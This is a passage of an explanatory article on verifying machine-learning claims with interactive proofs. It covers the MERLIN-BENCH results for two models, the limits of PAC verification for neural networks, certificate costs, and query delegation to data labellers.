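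Real models also make small errors that an exact test would reject. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) therefore allows for random noise in each estimate. If the true probability is 50% and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, independent estimates for an event and its opposite will often add up to 105%. A sum of 130% would be strong evidence of inconsistency, because it is more than four standard deviations from 100%.

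### One prover for many verifiers

A model trained only to prove GCDs would not be able to respond properly to a shuffled graph. The universal prover that Paradise hopes to train would avoid this limitation by taking the verifier's code as input along with each question.

Many certificates, including the Bézout coefficients for a GCD, can be written as short Lean proofs, so a model that writes good Lean proofs can handle many tasks with one verifier. This does not help with protocols that rely on the verifier's secret coin flips, such as the one for graph non-isomorphism.

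General-purpose language models can also read a protocol's rules and try to follow them. MERLIN-BENCH tests this on 100 tasks, each with a verifier whose soundness error is at most 2^(−23), about one in eight million. The model receives a problem, a description of the task and the required message format. It can write and run programs before and during its exchange with the verifier. The table shows the average number of tasks solved over three runs.

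| Type of task | Number of tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single certificate | 36 | 25.0 | 19.7 |
| Several rounds of questions | 40 | 21.0 | 9.3 |
| Lean, Dafny or DRAT | 24 | 16.0 | 12.3 |
| All | 100 | 62.0 | 41.3 |

These models had no special training for each verifier, yet Sol completed about half the multi-round tasks. Shu and colleagues also examined why the models failed on those tasks. In one run, Sol failed 16 of the 40. Seven of those failures involved practical errors with the protocol or the tools, as did 18 of Terra's 31. Sol had found the right method in eight of the tasks it failed.

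The percentages depend on how the researchers chose the tasks. Many of the underlying problems are hard in general, but each task has a hidden structure that makes it manageable. The researchers kept a task only if Sol could solve it within ten minutes when given the hidden structure and a reference solution, and if at least one weaker model failed. All the claims to be proved are true, so the benchmark measures how well models prove true claims, not how often they would answer an ordinary question incorrectly.

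Across 11 combinations of model and software, those that solved more of the other tasks also tended to solve more in Lean, Dafny and DRAT (rank correlation 0.83). This may be because there is a general skill of proving things to a verifier, or simply because stronger models do better at everything.

### Where PAC verification could be used

PAC verification has protocols for simple classes such as thresholds, unions of intervals and rectangles. When inputs are uniformly random, it also covers functions with a few large Fourier coefficients and some kinds of circuits. Most commercial AI systems are neural networks, which are much harder to cover.

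The number of examples is not the main obstacle. For common designs, a network's VC dimension d is at least on the order of its number of parameters. With d = 1 billion and ε = 10%, and ignoring constants, Mutreja and Shafer's lower bound for verification is about 3 million examples, while the general formula for learning gives about 100 billion. A protocol that came close to the lower bound would need far fewer examples than learning.

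The larger problem is that the honest prover has to know how good the best network is. Ordinary training produces one network and its loss, but no evidence that this network is close to the best. Under the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption, no efficient prover could provide this evidence for all data distributions. If an efficient protocol used only random examples, running its prover and verifier together would give an efficient agnostic learner. Small neural networks can compute parities, so this learner would predict noisy parities, which the assumption rules out. Feldman's result implies that letting the prover choose its queries would not help much.

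This argument concerns the worst case, and the success of neural networks suggests that real data are easier. Designers could limit a protocol to distributions on which training works well, but to prove completeness they would need a precise description of those distributions.

Verifying the training algorithm avoids the question of the best network, but it takes a lot of storage and computation. Suppose a company trains a billion parameters for 100,000 steps and publishes the answers to all 10^14 statistical queries in the kind of certificate that Ngo and Kim propose. At one byte per answer, the certificate would be 100 terabytes. With a tolerance of 1%, a user would need about 320,000 records, ignoring constants, and would have to compute a gradient on each record at every step. If the original training used 1,000 examples per step, checking would take about 320 times as much computation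 as training.

A more realistic use would be to treat the network as fixed and verify only a simple rule that uses its output. For example, a bank could use a network to score loan applicants and set a separate cutoff for each of 1,000 towns. The protocols for multi-thresholds could then show that no other set of cutoffs would do much better with these scores, but not that the scores themselves are good.

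Goldwasser and colleagues, and Mutreja and Shafer, present their protocols as theorems and do not report running them on real data. Simple query delegation is the part closest to existing practice. Companies that pay many people to label data have long mixed in questions with known answers to catch careless workers. Query delegation does the same, and its analysis shows how many known answers a buyer needs to trust the rest.
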